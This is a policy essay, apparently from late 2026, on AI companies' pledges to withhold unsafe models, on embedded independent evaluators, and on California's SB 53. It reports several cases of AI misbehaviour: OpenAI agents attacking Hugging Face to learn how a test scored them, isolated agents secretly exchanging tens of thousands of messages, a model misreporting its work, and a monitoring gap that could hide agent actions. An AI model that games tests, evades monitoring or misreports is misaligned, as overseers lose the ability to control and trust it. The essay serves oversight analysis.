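| GPT-2 (2019) | Small, because OpenAI had no products to sell | Publicity |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Sales to the general public | The expense of running the model for millions of users; publicity; fear of being blamed for an attack |
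| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Weeks of delayed work; frustrated customers | Repairing the company's reputation after the attack on Hugging Face |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A planned launch, just before a conference for developers | A product that was hard to sell; legal and political pressure |

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a company uses Astra through its own software, the task stops.

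The rival explanations are strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses would not want an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI might have held it back even if its managers cared only about sales. A scandal caused by a new model would also have come at a particularly bad time for the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general, who had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

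On the other hand, Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day that news of the cancellation broke. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to keep up with its rival, it would have had a strong reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra and fix the faults later. OpenAI probably had several motives for cancelling, and it is hard to tell whether the safety findings alone would have been enough.

A government's request can delay a release that the company never intended to delay. The limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 came from the US government, so these three models shouldn't count as examples of developers keeping a promise to withhold. Counting them would overstate how often companies withhold models by choice. The companies may have agreed with the limits, or might have imposed similar ones themselves, but their compliance is mainly evidence of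 what the government wanted.

### How the promises to withhold changed

Before OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or shelved these models in 2026, both companies had given themselves more freedom to release models. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that withholding a dangerous capability from its customers prevents less harm once people can get it elsewhere. If criminals can already download a model that writes good attack software, a second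 company's refusal to provide such software may only inconvenience honest users.

The usual reply is that this reasoning lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival released a model with very weak safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own while keeping them stronger than the rival's, a third company could cite OpenAI's change, and each step would look small. A second dangerous model may also add to the danger, contrary to OpenAI's reasoning, because it can have different weaknesses and reach people who never used the first. OpenAI's third condition addresses this objection in theory, but the company decides whether the condition is met.

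Outsiders could at least observe the clause's trigger, and OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause. In September 2026 the company cited safeguards, not a rival's model, to justify releasing Astra.

When Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it wrote that the rules could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now plans to delay a dangerous model only if it also has a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever other developers do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

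According to the new policy's introduction, the reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

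This argument depends on what a pause by one company would do. If customers and investors moved to competitors that took fewer precautions, those competitors would develop the dangerous capability at almost the same time. A pause might instead slow the whole field if it persuaded a government to act or gave staff at other companies an example to cite. Nobody has good evidence on which is more likely, since no leading developer has paused for long enough to find out. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge, because it benefits from concluding that it should keep going.

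Critics also object to the loss of fixed thresholds. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told TIME he was worried that without them the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute later advised Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic's condition has a further problem if other companies adopt it. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so at most one would have to delay. In a close race, when developers are most likely to hurry, none would. OpenAI's clause is narrower in this respect because it applies only if a rival has actually released a dangerous system, even if one is close behind.

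Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after it weakened its promise, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although it had kept the right to adjust its rules. Both companies were more cautious than their written commitments required. The weaker wording would matter more if a company had much more to lose by being cautious, because critics could no longer point to a sentence that it had broken.

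### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A company that publishes its models' weights can withhold a model only before release, because once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot get them back or stop others from removing the safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, can tighten Astra's safeguards or suspend an account if problems appear after release.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reputation on open-weight models and for a long time published no policy on when it would refuse to release a model. It was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said that DeepSeek had tested its models for the most serious dangers. The article noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce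 such tests.

DeepSeek published a policy on its website on 3 December 2026. Its Chinese title, as given in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, translates roughly as "Summary of DeepSeek's policy on managing systemic AI risks". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each of these, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing models and assigns it to one of three levels.

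| Level | The model's capability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests with the safeguards off, and approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
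| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Proof of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, with a written internal record, and approval |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that a new ethics committee must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. The committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal and product. It may invite external experts "when necessary", so DeepSeek decides whether outsiders take part. If the committee finds the risks unacceptable, DeepSeek will not proceed with the release.

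DeepSeek's policy is more careful than it had to be in two ways. The company compares models separately in each area of risk, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, so a model with mediocre general scores can still reach L3 if it is very good at, say, cyberattacks. DeepSeek also plans to test the weights without its online service's filters, because people who download the model won't have those filters. Testing the finished chatbot would greatly underestimate what they could do.

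The red lines are less definite. An article in Bulgarian, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, quotes DeepSeek as saying that they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that the company had crossed one.

A model's level can also change when other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that can help with cyberattacks slightly better than any open-weight model can. It belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, although it is as dangerous as before. This is much like OpenAI's clause about rivals, except that it applies automatically and DeepSeek doesn't have to announce anything.

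DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy, so following it has required no visible sacrifice. The policy separates approval for downloads from approval for the company's own online service, and Exame quotes it as stating that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. A company could therefore reserve its best model for paying customers and cite safety as the reason. DeepSeek may also have been responding to official pressure, because a Chinese standards committee had warned in September 2026 that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist being shut down.

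Whatever the motive, the policy is a big change for DeepSeek, which had received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) five months earlier. Other Chinese companies have tried a milder approach that lets them keep publishing weights while limiting one capability. According to the Bulgarian article, Alibaba and Tencent reduced their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them.

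### Releases without a system card

A developer can also release a model without publishing the evidence outsiders need to judge the decision. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, Google's term for a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental, but anyone could use it. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul.

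OpenAI did something similar with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI probably did not break the White House commitment of July 2023, which covers only models more powerful than the current frontier. But that limit allowed the company to sell a new and widely used model without the report that most people would expect.

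xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, described it as the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card about six weeks later. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which require openness in general terms, but not the 2023 promise to publish a report for each significant release. By the letter of its promises, then, the company that waited longest had the least clear duty to publish.

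A card published weeks after a model's release is much less useful than a prompt one. By then, customers have built products on the model and journalists have moved on to the next one, so a worrying test result is less likely to change anything. For consultation, the card would ideally come out before the release, so that people outside the company could object to its findings in time.

Chinese developers usually do not publish safety results for their models. The Bulgarian article cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Most of these companies had never promised to publish such tests. The count also presumably includes many small models that pose little danger, so the figure measures openness rather than recklessness.

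### Withheld models inside the company

A company may still use a model that it withholds from the public, a practice known as internal deployment. Staff can use the model to write software, run experiments or help train its successor, so the company loses some revenue but keeps many of the benefits. In explaining the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, Jain said that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models "released to users", as Rai paraphrased it, which implies that the bar for internal use is lower.

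OpenAI plans to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable. This makes sense because the faults may be correctable and training a large model from scratch is very expensive. But the word "shelved" could easily make readers think the model is out of use.

Refusing to release a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from an agent that escapes from the developer's own computers. Thieves could also steal a withheld model's weights. In some of the worst incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and other agents reached outside websites during training. The people whose systems they entered were not customers and had not agreed to anything.

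OpenAI wrote on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra had made safeguards more urgent "across all stages of the training process". It had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then resumed smaller work but kept a large training run for a future model on hold until 28 August.

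This pause is arguably better evidence of restraint than the limits on Astra's release, because it affected the company's own research. But it was short, and only OpenAI could verify it. Anyone can test whether a model is publicly available, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether a training run has stopped or whether staff are still using a model the company has declared too risky to sell.

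The main promises cover internal use unevenly. The Seoul signatories promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot contain, which ought to cover use inside the company. The White House commitment to publish a report applies only to public releases, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally for a year without writing a system card. Artists, unions and charities are even less likely to be consulted about such a model, since developers normally consult outsiders as part of a product launch.

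### The doubtful cases that pass

Models appear in this record because a company announced that it had found a problem. Outsiders seldom hear about a model that barely passed. A team may have wanted more time, or a manager may have read an ambiguous test result favourably, and the release would look the same as one nobody had doubts about.

Suppose two developers each assess ten models in a year and withhold one. At the first, the withheld model was the only doubtful one. The second had four doubtful models and released three of them. The public sees nine releases and one refusal from both, and the second might even get more praise if its refusal was more dramatic.

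Counting the models a company has withheld can make it look more or less careful than it is. A company may have withheld none because it is reckless, or because it found and fixed problems early in training. Withholding several may be a sign of care, but it may also mean that the company keeps building models it cannot control. Harm after release is also an unreliable guide to how careful a company was, because a dangerous model can go unexploited for months and a well-tested one can still fail.

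Written records made at the time would help. DeepSeek's policy requires one before it publishes the weights of an L3 model, but the record is internal. For each release, a developer could publish how far the model was from the threshold, which results the staff disagreed about and who made the final decision. OpenAI came fairly close to publishing the first of these with Astra's refusal rates. Jain told the public that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but no developer has yet volunteered that a model narrowly passed.

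## Independent evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems. They could find out which models barely passed their safety tests and whether a paused training run had really stopped.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. First, a model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Third, models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently. The attack on Hugging Face arose much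 earlier in development, so Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught it.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators a permanent place at the company and the same access as employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). These promises are unusually concrete. It is easy to check whether an evaluator has a badge, and a company that vetoed an unwelcome report would clearly be breaking its promise.

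Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that assess AI companies, published a letter setting out what such an arrangement would need. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
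- They can go to the board and the company's other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results, and the company cannot coerce them or retaliate.
- Each company brings in evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

Evaluators would most need access to the board when they disagreed with the chief executive about a release, because the board can overrule him. The pledge of desks and laptops offered evaluators a way to gather information, but did not necessarily let them reach anyone who could act on it.

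The Forum has an interest in the outcome. Its members include METR, which later became one of OpenAI's assessors, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims. Evaluators will tend to ask for more access than they need, but these evaluators also asked for independence and transparency, which would expose their own work to more scrutiny.

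On 22 September, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch, and that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. It did not name a partner or set any terms of access.

The same day, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted assessors to examine, which *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes in detail. The document is based on the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases held up and whether its staff had followed the conditions. It also wanted time to fix any faults before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

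On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its four steps include internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord commits companies to less than the two chief executives had already offered. A company could presumably satisfy it by having an auditor visit once a year to check that the controls exist and work, without giving the auditor a desk or a badge. A company that has made both promises can later judge itself by the easier one.

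### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, this could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

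Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed published terms. Under them, six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They want to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice.

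To answer these questions, Apollo gets relevant code and data and records of training runs, and it can question unfinished versions of a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

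METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. According to Zvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. The two organisations have provisionally agreed that METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the scope of that assessment.

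Transluce, a research group, has six weeks on site to review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group wants to learn how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The review is useful because a good result on a bad test is weak evidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways.

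OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, so it is the planned work most relevant to the promise to withhold unsafe models. If Transluce learned that managers had released a model despite a poor result, it would have a kind of evidence that nobody outside the company has had.

Goodfire is more like a contractor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is unusual for an auditor to work for a company that recently tried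 to buy it.

### The terms compared with the pledge

| Subject | Altman's pledge and the Forum's letter | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | "Continued" access, in a former employee's description of Altman's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Workplace | Desks, badges and laptops | Apollo works within OpenAI and Transluce works on site |
| Systems and data | The same access as employees or internal assessors | Selected models, data and records for an agreed set of questions; no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging tool |
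| Staff | "Employee-like" access | Apollo and Transluce can speak to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Freedom to publish findings | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

OpenAI came closest to meeting its pledge on working space and fell furthest short on access. An employee who hears a rumour about a failed test can ask a colleague in another team or search old messages, but an assessor in the pilot has to know what to request and then request it from the company.

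The rules on conversations are particularly restrictive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

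Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Without access to those logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to give it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

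Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or may have heard the story second-hand. But the same rule lets a company keep a true and damaging account out of a report. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes this riskier for OpenAI, because readers will suspect that the company is hiding something damaging.

These publication terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Under the new terms, OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell when a report has been heavily redacted.

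### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had recently worked on safety at OpenAI. The company had fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

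Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but Balesni's account fits the published terms. Zvi worries that the firings will also discourage the remaining staff from speaking freely to assessors. That seems likely, whatever the real reason for the firings.

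Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had helped uncover OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, told NPR that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". This is probably the most practical objection to the approved list. The people OpenAI chooses will presumably know the agreed subject well and may be honest, but they are unlikely to know about a problem that nobody thought to put on the agenda.

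Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. Different terms can be justified, because studying a training run requires different access from reviewing a set of tests, but they make it harder to compare the four reports or to tell whether OpenAI was more welcoming to assessors that asked for less.

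In September OpenAI wanted outsiders to check whether its staff had followed the conditions of its safety cases, but Zvi points out that none of the four assessments in November has that purpose. The assessors may learn a great deal about OpenAI's models and still be unable to tell the public whether the company keeps its commitments.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get the tools and models that matter most for checking the company's safety claims.

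OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but it had several proposals to work from. In May it published some recommendations of its own in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and the Forum's letter followed in September. In October METR recommended that outside investigators ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. More importantly, the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of the access Altman had said he would give, which did not depend on what other companies did.

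A better defence is that OpenAI started with something manageable. AI companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors, and METR, for example, also works with Anthropic. A short pilot lets both sides find out which restrictions are necessary. Zvi and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, both welcomed the pilot as a first step but criticised its scope. Whether it is a first step depends on the terms OpenAI offers next, so the planned second assessment by Transluce will be a useful check.

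Early reports from the pilot are not encouraging. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo will struggle to answer the question about internal use, which concerns what models do after that training. Apollo argued for employee-equivalent access in September but accepted much less seven weeks later, perhaps because it decided that some access was better than none.

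### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named an evaluator two months before OpenAI did. In mid-September it said it would embed staff from Accenture, a large consulting company, and pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a pooled fund or government should pay for such work, but that neither source of funding existed yet.

Faculty, the London firm leading the evaluation work, has belonged to Accenture since January 2026. Constantin reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates: a large fee and its reliance on Claude Code.

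Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but a small non-profit whose reputation depends on access to frontier models might find it harder to offend a developer, even if it takes no money from that developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluation partnerships with OpenAI between April 2025 and June 2026, and one with Anthropic in September.

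Amodei has since defended Anthropic's record more generally in a reply to Calvin, which Zvi reproduced. He argued that the company had made many commercially costly decisions for safety, including limiting access to Mythos, which he thought had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead over its competitors. Outsiders now have to take that claim largely on trust, but an embedded evaluator with access to the sales forecasts and internal discussions could check it.

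### What inside access has produced so far

The best-known investigation conducted inside a developer concerns the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent two days at OpenAI. The company then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. This finding is valuable because a developer that wanted only to stop cheating might secure the answer key, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

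Three people could not have read all that material carefully. To read it all on site, each would have had to get through nearly 3,900 messages or files a day (70,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,900). They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

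These weaknesses probably matter more for some conclusions than for others. Investigators can check a few logs to confirm that an agent broke into a system. They can be less sure that almost no agent considered warning a human, because an analysis agent could easily miss a brief or oddly worded example among thousands of messages.

METR and Redwood had more time for a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the company supplied their devices, which never left the building. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from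 being monitored.

This review is the best evidence that evaluators with inside access can find faults a developer has missed. OpenAI said it responded by fixing every weakness that affected the safeguards it relied on, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The public got only a broad summary of their 61-page report, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed.

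METR has also tried assessing several companies together. Each developer that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential information METR could make public. METR plans to repeat the exercise regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

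METR says this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also warned in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that robust "rogue deployments", in which AI agents keep running against their developer's wishes, would become much more plausible within months. Outsiders who can test only a finished product could not have said much about either judgment, because both depend on how companies run and supervise models internally.

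Reviewing a company's own risk report requires less access. METR did this for Anthropic in 2025, and in a more recent review it questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi. A reviewer may have other grounds for accepting a conclusion that the company argued for badly. But the criticism of the methods still matters, because Anthropic may reach the same conclusion if it uses them on a more dangerous model.

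None of these projects is known to have stopped a release. The evaluators have found specific faults and corrected a company's account of an incident. External red-teaming has achieved roughly the same, though the evaluators inside the companies had access to much more than the model.

### The case for and against a wider circle

OpenAI's four assessors are all technical organisations, as are METR and Redwood, and Accenture is a business consultancy. None of these arrangements includes a union, artists' body, news organisation or rights group, and this is reflected in the assessors' questions, which are about whether models deceive or disobey their developers. Nobody has asked the assessors to find out whose recordings a voice model was trained on, or what a company did with advice from child-safety experts.

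The Forum's letter asks for evaluators with different perspectives, which could include such groups, though the signatories may have meant different kinds of technical expertise. Civil society has had some part in the wider debate about evaluation, but that is far short of having an evaluator inside a company. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford and other institutions invited people from civil society, universities, industry and government to a workshop on outside evaluation. Many speakers wanted better legal protection for evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

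The main argument for including these groups is that an embedded evaluator can see a model during training, when the developer may still be able to change the choice of data and the purpose of the product. Sora's artists, by contrast, joined after OpenAI had built the model.

Evaluators from press-freedom groups or actors' unions would also notice things that AI safety specialists might miss. A press-freedom group might recognise an attempt to identify a journalist's source in a log of requests that a specialist in deceptive models would take for an ordinary search. Including such groups would also make the evaluators as a group more independent, because AI safety is a small field in which researchers move between developers and the organisations that assess them. Apollo has published several studies jointly with OpenAI, whereas an actors' union is unlikely to need OpenAI as a research partner.

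The arguments against including outsiders are also fairly strong, at least if they would work inside the companies with access to internal systems. Most of the current work requires people who can read training records and design experiments on unfinished models. Even specialists found the Hugging Face material hard to interpret. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and some of the material could help criminals.

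Journalists could get access only by accepting OpenAI's control over redactions, which would mean giving up much of what makes a reporter useful. Some creators and publishers are also suing developers. OpenAI is very unlikely to open its training data voluntarily to an organisation that is suing it over that data, and the organisation's lawyers might not want its staff bound by a confidentiality agreement.

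A seat could also be of little use to the group that took it. One representative of "creators" among dozens of engineers would have trouble following the work and could not speak for illustrators, actors and novelists all together. The company could still mention the representative in its announcements, a practice Sloane and colleagues described as participation-washing.

These groups could get much of the benefit of direct access by choosing some of the questions and leaving the technical assessors to answer them. A performers' union might ask whether its members' recordings were in the training data for a new voice model. An assessor with access to the data could search for a sample of them and publish the answer, without showing the union the rest of the data. The union could use the answer in negotiations before the release, and the company would keep most of its secrets.

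This would work only if the developer let the assessor investigate the question and publish an unwelcome answer. OpenAI's current terms would probably not allow that, because they limit each assessor to an agreed subject and let the company withhold material to protect its intellectual property. But OpenAI says it wants assessors with "diverse expertise and approaches", and adding one question from a union to the next agreement would be a much smaller concession than giving the union a desk at the company.

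## When a public promise can be enforced by law

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors last for weeks or months, and the company can offer worse terms next time. A legal duty is harder to withdraw, but members of the public usually cannot sue a developer for breaking a voluntary commitment, because announcing an intention publicly does not create a contract with them.

A public promise can gain legal force in several ways. A legislature can require companies to follow the policies they publish, and a consumer-protection agency can treat a false assurance as deception. Shareholders and state attorneys general can sometimes hold a company to the purpose in its founding documents.

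### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to "large" developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a summary for lawyers, large developers must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply matters most, because developers could previously ignore their own frameworks without breaking any law.

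A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. xAI's late model card for Grok 4 would probably violate the deadline today.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition would not normally cover a voice generator that puts thousands of actors out of work.

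SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misstating whether they are following their frameworks, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over these duties, for up to $1 million per violation, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Legislators had lowered the limit from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions from a release would probably worry more about publicity from a state lawsuit than about a single fine.

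A large developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore move a threshold instead of meeting it, as it can under the Seoul commitments, but it can't ignore the old threshold while leaving it on its website.

Some of the information goes only to the government. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Legislators made those summaries confidential, so the public still depends on the company to disclose any dangerous model it hasn't released.

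Unlike the public, certain employees can sue a developer themselves if it retaliates against them for disclosing a catastrophic risk. This right may do more to enforce the promises than the fines, because the people most likely to know about a breach can report it more safely.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

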